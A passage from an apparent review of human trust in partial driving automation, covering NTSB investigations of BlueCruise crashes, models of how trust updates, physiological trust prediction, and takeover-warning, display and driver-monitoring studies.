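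His long experience with the car may also have misled him. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle and make the car brake suddenly in traffic. Ford accepted more misses to get fewer false alarms. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Someone who had often seen the car stop behind queues at lower speeds could reasonably have expected it to do the same at 75 mph.

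The NTSB nevertheless ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor. It noted that the driver had owned the car since it was new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and had shown knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. But none of this shows that he knew about this particular limit.

In Philadelphia, a 23-year-old driver hit a stopped car while travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The camera system recorded her gaze as directed at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. However, a photograph it took two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark object that looked like a phone.

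NTSB investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen, so it could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one reading a phone held there.

The NTSB attributes her inattention partly to overreliance on BlueCruise, but the evidence for this is weaker than in the San Antonio crash. Investigators could not examine her phone or find out how much she had used the system. They estimated that her blood alcohol level was about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. Alcohol and speed might have been enough to cause the crash even if she had not trusted the car too much.

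ArcaMax reported that a Ford spokesperson called alcohol impairment a key factor and said the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." Alcohol better explains the Philadelphia crash than the one in San Antonio, where police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver. The driver of the stationary Honda in San Antonio, who died, was heavily intoxicated. The lack of defects also does not address the NTSB's main criticism of the monitoring system, that its design let brief glances restart the count.

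The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order recalls, escalated its own investigation of BlueCruise after the crashes, according to Carscoops.

### Does complacency explain the crashes?

The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. This definition describes behaviour rather than trust. When the NTSB concludes that a driver's distraction stemmed from overreliance, the explanation is therefore nearly circular, because it attributes the driver's failure to watch the road to a failure to monitor the car.

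The explanation is informative only if the driver would have paid more attention without the automation. That is plausible, but an investigation of a single crash cannot test it. People also look at navigation screens when driving by hand, and drivers in the four-week Volvo study were often distracted during manual driving too.

The NTSB also explains that overreliance might develop as drivers learn through continued use that the system can handle certain situations, such as a straight road with little traffic, and stop paying attention in them. This matches Lee and See's feedback loop and fits the conditions in San Antonio. But the detailed gaze record covers only five seconds, so investigators would need records from the driver's first weeks with the car to tell whether he had become less attentive with experience or had always driven this way.

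### Limits of evidence from crashes

Recorded data are often more reliable than drivers' accounts. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was definitely paying attention to the road, and the Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph. In 2026, a driver in Katy, Texas, told police that his Tesla's self-driving software was on when the car hit a house and killed a woman inside. NTSB investigators found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*.

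A car cannot record what its driver expected it to do. The Mountain View driver died, the San Antonio driver declined an NTSB interview through his lawyer, and the agency was unable to interview the Philadelphia driver. Investigators therefore had to infer these drivers' trust from their behaviour and what they had told other people.

Crashes are also a biased sample of supervised driving. An attentive driver will usually avoid a stopped car that is visible for 12 seconds, so investigators of such crashes will mostly find inattentive drivers. They do not see the many trips on which a driver looked away and did not crash. To estimate how much distraction adds to the risk, researchers need to know how often drivers are distracted when they do not crash. If drivers were distracted for a third of their time with the automation on, as in one of the Volvo groups, about a third of crashes would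 involve distraction even if it had no effect on safety.

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such crashes and Ford reported 35. But Tesla learned of 83% of its cases from data that the cars transmitted, while Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect such crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database is probably missing some crashes, so the difference between the two totals is little evidence of which company's drivers supervise their cars better.

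## Mathematical models of changing trust

A mathematical model of trust uses the successes and errors a person has seen to predict what they will expect next. Researchers then compare the prediction with what the person reports or does. With a good enough model, designers could warn users before they relied on a system too much. This was Kaneko and Yamada's aim in their work with dynamic structural equation modelling.

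Many of these models describe how reliable a person thinks a system is. Perceived reliability is narrower than trust, since someone may expect a car to handle 99% of junctions and still not want to depend on it at the next one.

### Judging a computer that classifies ships

Some of the most detailed data come from three experiments in which students at the University of Western Australia identified ships on a map with a computer's help. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of them. On each trial, the student sorted a vessel into one of six classes, such as cargo ships, and rated their confidence. They then saw the computer's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. Finally, they used a slider to estimate the probability that the computer would classify the next vessel correctly.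 The slider returned to 50% each time, so students had to re-enter their estimate even if it had not changed.

The computer's reliability depended on the group, and nobody told the students when it changed.

| Experiment | Group | Reliability of the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 90% for 40 trials, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 trials, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for 160 trials |
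| 2 | Start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 trials each |
| 2 | Start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 trials each |
| 3 | Small drop | 90% for 40 trials, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Medium drop | 90% for 40 trials, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% for 40 trials, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 |

On average, students' estimates of the computer's reliability moved towards the true value but lagged behind it. The most recent outcome had a large effect on these estimates. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that after a period of low reliability, students gave lower estimates even once the computer had become reliable again.

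Students accepted more recommendations when they thought the computer was more reliable than they were, as expected from Lee and Moray's work on self-confidence. After a period of low reliability, however, their reliability estimates and their acceptance of recommendations diverged. A model that predicts the estimates perfectly could therefore still predict reliance incorrectly.

Reacting strongly to the latest error was a mistake in these experiments because the researchers had fixed the number of correct recommendations in each block of eight or ten trials. In the 90% phases of the third experiment, for example, the computer made exactly one error in each block of ten trials, so after that error it was certain to be right for the rest of the block. Outside the laboratory, errors often cluster, such as when fog sets in, and reacting strongly to the latest one then makes more sense.

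### Three rules for updating an estimate

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to the judgements of 240 of these students. Three of the models are simple enough to work through by hand.

The beta rule is a Bayesian method that assumes the computer's reliability never changes. The person starts as if they had already seen p successes and q errors, and then counts real ones:

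estimate = (p + successes) / (p + q + successes + errors)

The sum p + q is the prior weight, which measures how firmly the person holds their initial opinion. Every outcome counts equally, however long ago it happened, so each new outcome changes the estimate less as experience builds up. With a prior weight of 10 and an estimate of 0.78, an error on the first trial lowers the estimate by about 7 percentage points. After 100 trials, an error lowers it by less than 1 percentage point.

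Under the delta rule, the person compares each outcome with what they expected and moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for an error, and α is the learning rate. The resulting estimate is a weighted average in which older outcomes count for less. The last five outcomes carry 88% of the weight at a learning rate of 0.35 and 14% at a rate of 0.03.

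The delta rule also offers a different explanation for Yang and colleagues' finding that an error lowers trust almost three times as much as a success raises it. If the estimate is 0.75, an error is 0.75 away from it and a success only 0.25 away, so the error has three times the effect even though the person weights both equally. The beta rule produces the same ratio. This is probably not the whole explanation, because both rules predict a much smaller imbalance when trust is lower, and Yang and colleagues detected no such difference between their groups.

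In the two-kernel delta rule, a person keeps two estimates of the computer's reliability, one with a slow learning rate and one with a fast rate. They normally use the slow estimate. They switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a difference that large probably means the reliability has changed.

The average student in the first experiment's high-reliability group had a starting estimate of 0.78, a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.31. The table uses these values for a run of ten successes, two errors and another success. The last column shows the beta rule with the same starting estimate and an invented prior weight of 10.

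| After | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Two-kernel rule | Beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ten successes | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| First error | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Second error | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Another success | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

With the two-kernel rule, the first error has little effect, but the second pushes the difference past the threshold and the estimate falls to 0.42. A single success then brings it back to 0.79. A student who expected to be right 70% of the time without the computer would have reason to overrule it once, right after the second error, and then to accept its advice again. With the beta rule, the same student would never have reason to overrule it.

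The slow estimate could also explain why a period of poor performance has a lasting effect. At a rate of 0.03, it takes about 23 successes in a row to close half the gap between the estimate and 1.

### Which rule fits best, and for whom

Strickland and colleagues scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data and subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter. The two-kernel rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, the group that started at 55%, the best model was one in which people judge by a single past outcome they recall. This was largely due to one student with unusual answers, and without that student the two-kernel rule came first there too.

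The ordinary delta rule did fairly well. Because it has only one learning rate, it could match either the students' sharp reactions to the latest outcome or their gradual adjustment over many trials, but not both well. The beta rule did poorly because it doesn't factor in how recent an outcome is.

These results are for whole groups, and individuals differed a great deal. For 83% of students, one model was clearly the best, though the best model differed from student to student. Among these students, the two-kernel rule was the best for between 17% and 48%, depending on the group. It still scored best in most group comparisons because the scores are added across students, so a large advantage for some can outweigh a small disadvantage for others.

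Another model describes people who keep an estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then form a new one from the trials since the apparent change. Depending on the group, this model was the best for up to 37% of the clearly classified students, while the beta rule was the best for at most 9%. The beta rule assumes that the computer doesn't change, but it was the best for only 4% even in the group whose computer stayed at 75% throughout.

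In the simplest model, the student doesn't learn. The student has one fixed estimate, and any variation around it is random. The paper reports that this model best described 7% to 47% of clearly classified students, although its table gives 4% for the group with the large drop. In the third experiment, the share rose as the drop became smaller, from 4% with the large drop to 26% with the medium one and 47% with the small one. Some of these students may not have been trying. But everyone in this experiment was told at the start that the computer had been 90% reliable in the past. A student in the small-drop group who answered "90%" every time would have been exactly right for 120 of the 160 trials and 20 points too high for the rest.

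The comparison shows which rule best summarises judgements that students had already made, but does not test whether a rule fitted to some students predicts the judgements of others. The students had only one task and learned the right answer every time. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busier people might track reliability less closely.

### When reported beliefs do not move

Participants repeated their previous answer even more often in another dataset. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The rating was identical to the previous one in 67.3% of trials and changed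 by less than five points in another 9%.

An earlier analysis had found that people change their beliefs too little. For each point of change required by a version of the beta rule, the reported belief changed by only 0.49 points. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at the ratings that did change, the figure was 0.95. The apparent reluctance to change beliefs therefore came partly from combining many unchanged ratings with a smaller number that changed a lot.

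People may still have learned something in the two-thirds of trials where their ratings did not change, if they rounded their answers. Suppose someone's belief rises from 72% to 73%, then to 74% and 76%, and they always answer to the nearest ten. Their ratings are 70, 70, 70 and 80, which don't show the first two changes and make the third look like a jump of ten points instead of two. Rounding would hide small changes and exaggerate the rest, so the figure of 0.95 is not good evidence that people update almost perfectly either, and Biswas and colleagues do not claim that it is.

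Other results fit the idea that people change their answer only when they have a strong enough reason. Ratings changed more often when the outcome was further from what the person expected. They also changed slightly more often in the first three trials of a task (about 37%) than in later trials (29% to 33%).

Some participants never changed their rating within a task, and their initial accuracy does not explain this. Those who never changed their rating within any of the three tasks started about 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy, as did the other participants, who reduced their error to 21 points by the end of a task.

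Reliance can change without a change in reported trust, as it did slightly in Holland and colleagues' colour task, so people whose ratings stay the same may still have learned when to use the AI. To tell whether a person's trust has stayed the same or only their rating has, researchers would have to model ratings and choices together. Biswas and colleagues leave this to future work.

Assigning individuals to models is also risky because each person gave only ten ratings per task. Biswas and colleagues simulated people who followed a known rule and checked whether their method could identify it. The method correctly identified 60% of the simulated people who never updated, and between 4% and 48% of those who followed each of the other rules they report.

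### Bayesians, disbelievers and oscillators

Some researchers group people by how their trust changes over time. Guo and Yang found three types among people who used automation that was right 70% to 90% of the time. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as a version of the beta rule predicts, "disbelievers" had very low trust throughout, and "oscillators" had trust that fluctuated widely.

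Chung and Yang looked for the same types with a less reliable system in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*. In each of 100 ten-second trials, their 130 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target and checked four drone photographs for a person, who counted as a threat. They could see the display for only one task at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial and was right in 62% to 70% of trials, depending on the group. After learning whether the detector had been right, participants rated their trust in it.

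The researchers fitted a beta rule to each person, with one weight for successes and another for errors. They then grouped people by their average trust and by how far their ratings were from the rule's predictions. They classified 91 people as Bayesians, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators, and these proportions did not differ significantly between levels of reliability.

Chung and Yang classed 70% of these people as "Bayesian", but they did not compare the beta rule with a delta rule, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that the beta rule was the best model for very few of the students who classified ships. Their label means that a flexible beta rule came close to a person's ratings. It came almost as close for the disbelievers, who differed mainly in trusting the detector less. Many of the Bayesians may also have changed their trust very little. With the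 average parameter values for this group, an error on the first trial lowers predicted trust by about a third of a percentage point. The oscillators may have been following a rule that the researchers did not test, since a delta rule with a fast learning rate would also produce wide swings in trust.

The types did differ in behaviour. Disbelievers followed the detector without looking at the photographs in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesians. The disbelievers' extra checking did not significantly improve their detection scores, and it left them less time for the joystick task. They averaged 963 points out of 1,500, and the Bayesians averaged 1,082.

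All three types would have benefited from trusting the detector's two answers differently, which a single trust rating cannot show. In the group with a 62% reliable detector, "Clear" was right 54 times out of 56, while "Danger" was right only 8 times out of 44. The best strategy with this detector was to believe "Clear" and to check after "Danger". None of the updating rules above can represent that strategy, because each keeps only one estimate for the whole system.

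Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from a questionnaire completed beforehand. Seven of the 28 traits differed significantly between the types. Disbelievers, for example, expected less of automation, and oscillators were more extraverted than disbelievers. With 28 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences on average.

The researchers used the seven traits to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction. They built it from four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, where it was right 70% of the time. Always guessing "Bayesian" would have been right for 70% of the whole sample, but the tree also correctly identified some disbelievers and oscillators, which that guess would always miss. The test was not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the seven traits using data from all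 participants, including those in the test.

### Confident and sceptical drivers

Rules that update trust after each trial need a clear success or error, but most of a drive has neither. Models of drivers' trust therefore tend to use other information, such as the state of the road, the driver's earlier ratings or signals from the driver's body.

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) tested whether sorting people into types improves predictions. Participants watched a recording of a simulated Level 2 car passing through ten junctions, braking late and hard at some of them. They could press a key to show that they wanted to take over, and they rated their trust after each junction.

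The analysis covered 138 viewers who had seen the car brake badly early enough for their trust to recover. From each person's ratings, the researchers calculated 12 features, including initial trust and how fast trust fell after bad braking. A clustering program then divided the viewers into two groups, 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical". The skeptical viewers started with less trust, lost it faster and trusted the car less during the recovery.

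Liu and colleagues then compared one model for everybody with a separate model for each type of person. In the version that inferred trust from the conditions at each junction and the viewer's key presses, using separate models reduced the squared error in predicting trust by 31% and raised the score for predicting takeovers by 22%. Dividing people by age, gender or driving style helped far less and sometimes made the predictions worse.

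A carmaker could expect smaller gains than these with a new customer, because the researchers assigned people to a type using their ratings from the whole drive, including the ratings that the model then had to predict. Knowing that someone was a sceptic therefore already indicated that their later trust would be low. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short period of use would be enough to identify a new driver's type, but they did not test this. The participants also watched a video at home and had no car to control.

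### Estimating trust from the body

Drivers cannot keep rating their trust as they drive, so researchers have tried to estimate it from physical signals. In Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, 59 students played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car while sensors recorded their heart rate, skin conductance and gaze. Skin conductance rises with arousal because arousal increases sweating. The drive included eight events, and for one group the car issued a correct takeover request at all of them. For a second group, four of the requests were false alarms, and for a third, the car missed four of the hazards.

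Every 25 seconds, the students rated their trust from 0 to 10. Trust averaged 8.0 with correct requests, 7.7 with false alarms and 5.6 with misses. Since false alarms had not significantly reduced trust, the researchers left that group out. They used the other two to train a program to tell from the 25 seconds of signals before a rating whether that rating was at least 5, which counted as trust.

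The program was right 81.6% of the time. Always answering "trust" would have been right 78.3% of the time, because 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were 5 or higher. The headline result is an F1 score of 89.1%, compared with 87.8% for always answering "trust". The F1 score combines the share of "trust" predictions that were correct with the share of trusting moments that the program identified.

In a fairer test, with equal numbers of trusting and distrusting ratings, the program was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the signals contained some information, though it is less clear what it was. Each student supplied dozens of ratings, and Ayoub and colleagues do not report excluding all of a student's ratings from training when testing the program on that student. The program might therefore have learned to recognise individuals, such as a trusting student with a naturally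 fast heartbeat. The most useful signal was peak heart rate, and a higher rate went with more trust, the opposite of what one would expect if distrustful drivers were anxious.

The results were worse on real roads. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla around Delft and Rotterdam, partly with its driving support on, and squeezed a sensor on the thumb whenever they felt at risk. The researchers wanted to detect these moments of perceived risk, which is related to trust but not the same thing.

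Skin conductance rose on average when drivers felt at risk, but it was too inconsistent to be useful for individual events, fewer than half of which stood out from ordinary driving. A neural network given ten seconds of skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size reached a validation accuracy of 46.2%, and it labelled as uneventful 36.2% of the moments when drivers had reported risk. Heart rate fell slightly as drivers moved from quiet to busy motorways. Stapel and colleagues think this happened because the drivers had been driving for longer. Trust can also change over the course of a drive, so a program's estimates of trust could easily reflect time spent driving instead.

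Some of the failure may come from errors in the drivers' reports. Half of the drivers said they sometimes forgot to squeeze the sensor, and half said they sometimes squeezed it late, so even a perfect detector would have scored badly against their reports.

### Predicting when a driver switches the automation off

A model can also aim at reliance itself. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, predicted for each second of a drive whether the driver would have the automation on. The model is a hybrid because trust, perceived risk and mental workload change gradually, while the automation is either on or off. The equation for trust is:

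trust in the next second = a × trust now + b × roadworks + c

The roadworks variable is 1 when the car is passing through a construction zone and 0 otherwise. Risk and workload have equations of the same form. Each driver has a personal threshold for trust, perceived risk and workload. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold.

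In an invented example, a is 0.98, b is −0.008 and c is 0.016, and risk is too high and workload too low for either to make the driver use the automation. Trust settles at 0.8 on an ordinary road and falls towards 0.4 in roadworks. If the driver's threshold is 0.6, they switch the automation off after about 35 seconds of roadworks. If the roadworks last a minute, trust falls to about 0.52 and then takes another 17 seconds to rise back above the threshold.

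Jeevanandam and Jain fitted a separate model to each of 16 people who drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city. The drivers could switch the automation on and off freely, and they rated their trust, risk and workload when the car stopped at junctions. For 13 of the 16 drivers, the models correctly predicted whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time. This accuracy partly reflects how rarely many drivers touched the switch. For one driver, the model predicted no change and was right 90% of the time.

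As a harder test, the researchers took the seven drivers whose models had fitted well, refitted each model to the first half of the drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 100% and exceeded 80% for four drivers. For one driver, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half from about five minutes of earlier driving. But the researchers had picked these seven because the model fitted their whole drive, including the half it was later used to predict. They did not test the model on new drivers, and predictions for a new driver would first require some of that person's ratings and choices.

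The model also has no term for automation errors, because the automation never failed in this experiment. It therefore cannot predict how a driver would react to an error or how trust would recover afterwards. In the model, trust changes the same way whether the automation is on or off, which rules out the feedback loop described by Lee and See. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to let trust depend on whether the automation is in use.

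## Tests of ways to support handover and supervision

Researchers have tried to prepare drivers for automation failures by training them, showing them what the car detects and warning them when they look away. Many tests judge these measures partly by how much drivers trust the car afterwards. But a display can raise drivers' trust without helping them avoid a crash, and a measure may make them safer even if it lowers their trust.

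*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports results for two displays that told drivers how uncertain the car was. A simple humanlike symbol made drivers more aware of the situation and raised their trust. With a set of abstract bars, drivers took control sooner but trusted the automation less. The bars rated poorly, but they may have been more useful to drivers in a dangerous situation.

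### The steps of a takeover

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues divide a takeover into stages. The driver looks up from the other task, scans the road and decides what to do, moves hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. When the car issues a takeover request, the driver must first notice the alarm. In a silent failure there is no alarm, so a driver who is looking elsewhere may never start the takeover.

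The stages can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still scanning the road. A driver who reacts quickly may therefore not have understood the situation. In the ransomware experiment described earlier, one driver crashed four seconds after taking control from a car that was driving correctly.

In an invented example, a driver needs half a second to notice the alarm, one second to look up, three seconds to understand the scene and one second to act. A warning four seconds ahead forces this driver to act before understanding what is wrong, while a warning ten seconds ahead leaves 4.5 seconds to spare. Earlier warnings also seem to raise drivers' trust without confusing them, according to an experiment by Wu and colleagues cited in *From Overtrust to Distrust*. Combining three kinds of signal had no clear advantage over combining two.

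A car can give a long warning only if it recognises the problem early. At 100 kilometres per hour, it covers 278 metres in ten seconds and 417 metres in fifteen. A map can show a motorway exit at that distance, but the car's sensors may not detect a stopped vehicle around a bend until much later. The Uber test car first detected the woman in Tempe less than six seconds before it hit her. Tests with long warnings therefore apply best to handovers that a car can plan.

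*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the takeover warning should depend on the situation. In two studies, one set in the countryside and one in a city, people typed text or searched for images while the car drove. The researchers varied the warning time and whether the warning appeared in the driver's forward view or lower down. They propose longer warnings in the forward view for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter warnings lower down for hazards in simple surroundings. To test this proposal, researchers would have to compare a car that switches between the two kinds of warning with one that always uses the same kind.

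### Practising takeovers

Drivers can also prepare before they set off. One simulator experiment compared four groups of people. Before using a Level 3 car, one group read a description of takeover requests, another practised responding to one, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Everyone then went through two takeover situations.

Preparation helped more in the first situation than in the second, probably because the first takeover gave the unprepared drivers the practice they had missed. On a real road, however, the first takeover may be more dangerous than later ones.

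The unprepared group reported the most trust, before and after the drive. A carmaker that judged the training by trust ratings might therefore drop it. Trust rose in all four groups after people used the system, so preparation did not stop the prepared groups from gaining confidence in it.

Most takeover studies let participants practise first, so their results may overstate how well prepared drivers are for their first takeover request. *From Overtrust to Distrust*, for example, attributes its drivers' steady reaction times to the takeover they had practised beforehand. This is plausible, but the study had no unpractised group for comparison.

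Neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts. Someone who practises a takeover at a car dealership may not receive a real takeover request for months. Practice with requests may also not prepare people for failures that come without a request, although the Munich drivers who had received requests reacted sooner to such a failure.

### What drivers hear before first use

In another simulator experiment, 40 people received an introduction meant to either raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 car. They then had another task to do during a 17-minute motorway drive. Partway through the drive, they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

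The introductions produced a moderate difference in reported trust. People who had received the favourable introduction looked less at the road and the dashboard and more at their task. When the obstacle appeared, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average to take over. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 32 metres in that time. Their smallest time to collision was also 0.93 seconds shorter on average.

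Six people in the favourable group hit the obstacle and nobody in the other group did. If each group had 20 people, all six crashes would fall in the same group by chance only about one time in fifty.

In two other situations, where taking over was optional, the favourable group had 3.65 to 5 times the other group's odds of overruling the car, according to the published summary. This is unexpected, because people who trust a car more should overrule it less. The summary may have reversed the comparison, or some people may have felt more at ease trying the controls.

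Even so, this is some of the best evidence that raising trust can make a takeover more dangerous. Manchon and colleagues found that initial trust made no difference to how well people responded to an unplanned takeover request, but they compared people who already differed in trust, whereas this study varied the introduction people heard. The introduction may also have affected behaviour directly, by suggesting how closely the researchers expected participants to watch the road.

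If carmakers describe their systems too negatively, drivers will trust them too little, and a Level 3 driver who watches the road throughout gets little benefit from the system. A specific explanation may work better than a general impression. Kraus et al. found that trust barely fell during a malfunction when they had explained beforehand that it might happen, but they did not show that these participants would have taken over any better.

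### Continuous feedback

Drivers could follow the automation as it nears its limits, but a takeover request comes only at the end of that process. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, tested whether drivers do better if they can see or hear the automation nearing its limits. In a simulator, 48 people drove with adaptive cruise control. The first experiment compared separate warnings with continuous information about how close the system was to those limits.

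An invented example shows what drivers could gain. Suppose the cruise control can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. The car is closing on a slow lorry at 15 metres per second and has not yet begun to brake. The braking it needs to avoid a collision is:

needed braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

The deceleration needed to avoid a collision is 1.1 metres per second squared at a gap of 100 metres, 1.9 at 60 metres and 3.0 at 37.5 metres. A warning that sounds only when the needed deceleration reaches the car's limit of 3.0 comes 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver with a continuous display could have watched the figure rise for the four seconds before that.

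Drivers who received continuous feedback relied on the cruise control more appropriately than those who received only warnings. They also understood the system better and more often stepped in early when it failed. In a second experiment, a display combining visuals and sound worked better than either alone. These improvements in behaviour are more convincing than a rise in trust.

However, drivers with adaptive cruise control still have to steer, so they were probably watching the road anyway. A driver who has both hands free and is holding a phone may never look at the display, though they might hear it. Seppelt and Lee also caution that continuous displays take up attention, and that designers have to keep this demand low.

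### Displays for silent failures

A car can show how close it is to a limit only if it detects the limit. In a silent failure, its picture of the road may be wrong. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether drivers can spot such errors when the car displays that picture on the windscreen.

The 48 participants, aged 23 to 42, owned or were familiar with cars with driving automation. One group had no added display. A second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a fourth saw both. Half the conditions were in daylight and half at night.

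Each driver met six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. The car gave no warning, but the display contained clues. The box that should have surrounded the hazard was missing, or the planned path ran through the hazard.

Boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path raised their trust the most. The displays seemed to improve takeovers mainly by improving awareness, so a carmaker that chose the display with the highest trust ratings might not have chosen the one that helped most in a takeover.

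Higher trust was also probably not desirable here, since the car failed six times in one session. After that, it would be reasonable to trust the display's information but not the car's driving.

The results are preliminary. Each combination of the four displays and two lighting conditions had an average of only six drivers. Participants rated their own awareness, and people who have just handled an emergency well may conclude that they had been aware of it. After the first few failures, participants could also expect more, whereas a car owner might go for months without one.

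Another limitation of missing boxes is that they help only drivers who have already seen the pedestrian. A missing box can show these drivers that the car has not detected the pedestrian, when they might otherwise wait for the car to brake. Unlike a missing box, a planned path that runs through an obstacle is visible, but only to a driver who looks ahead.

### Displays that adapt to the driver

Extra information also takes effort to read. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) proposes that the car show it only when it would help, based on a running estimate of the driver's trust and workload.

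The car decides whether to draw boxes around cars and pedestrians using a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when important facts are hidden. The hidden facts are whether the driver's trust and workload are each high or low. The car estimates the probability of each hidden state from whether the driver has taken over and where the driver is looking. It then chooses whether to show the boxes, aiming for the highest total score over time.

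The score rewards trust that matches the car's reliability:

| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| High trust | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Later points count for less, so a point one second ahead is worth about 37% of a point now.

The researchers estimated how drivers respond from eight short simulator drives by each of ten people. They excluded six other participants whose eye-tracking data were incomplete or poor. In the fitted model, the boxes tended to keep trust higher and raised workload, as the researchers had expected.

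The method produced a rule that shows the boxes whenever reliability is low. When the car is more reliable and no pedestrians are present, the rule tends to hide the boxes if the driver's workload is high. If pedestrians are present, it may show the boxes even when workload is high.

Showing the boxes at low reliability is puzzling, because the score penalises high trust in an unreliable car and the model's simulations suggest that the boxes keep trust high even when reliability is low. Akash and colleagues argue that the boxes let drivers make informed decisions, which may be true, but the score doesn't reward informed decisions.

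The trust estimate also adds little to what the car can already detect. In the fitted model, drivers with low trust always take over and drivers with high trust almost never do, so an estimate of low trust means little more than that the driver took over. The estimate would not distinguish a driver who trusts the car too much from one who trusts it just enough if both left the automation on.

The researchers also defined "reliability" in an unusual way. They rated the car as highly reliable if it stopped more than 15 metres before the stop line, and as unreliable if it stopped less than 5 metres before the line or crossed it. Trust in a car that stopped 4 metres before the line would therefore count as over-trust, even though the car stopped correctly.

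Akash and colleagues had not yet tried the rule on drivers, but planned to. They also fitted one model to everybody. Liu and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, later found that sceptical viewers lost trust faster than confident ones. A display that treated both groups alike could show the boxes too late to one and needlessly to the other. In the drone task, a much simpler rule based only on recent choices was enough to time a written message that changed what people did.

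### Rules for driver monitoring

All these displays depend on the driver looking at the road, or at least at the windscreen, so regulators have begun to require cars to check where drivers are looking. Nkusi and colleagues explain that earlier partially automated systems, approved under UN Regulation 79, typically checked only for hands on the wheel. For new approvals, UN Regulation 171 requires the car to detect when the driver is not watching the road, using the driver's gaze, or head position if it cannot track the eyes. Drivers who keep watching the road may take their hands off the wheel.

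Regulation 171 applies in countries that approve cars under the UN's rules, which the United States does not. Many cars already on the road also have the older hands-on systems. Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, has its own protocol for monitoring drivers. Nkusi and colleagues built both sets of limits into their simulator:

| | UN Regulation 171 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
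| When the warning starts | After 5 seconds of looking away without a break | After a total of 10 seconds of looking away within 30 |
| What cancels it | 0.2 seconds of looking at the road | 2 seconds of looking at the road |

If the driver did not respond, the warnings became more frequent, then changed to a request to take control, and finally to a notice that the system would shut down.

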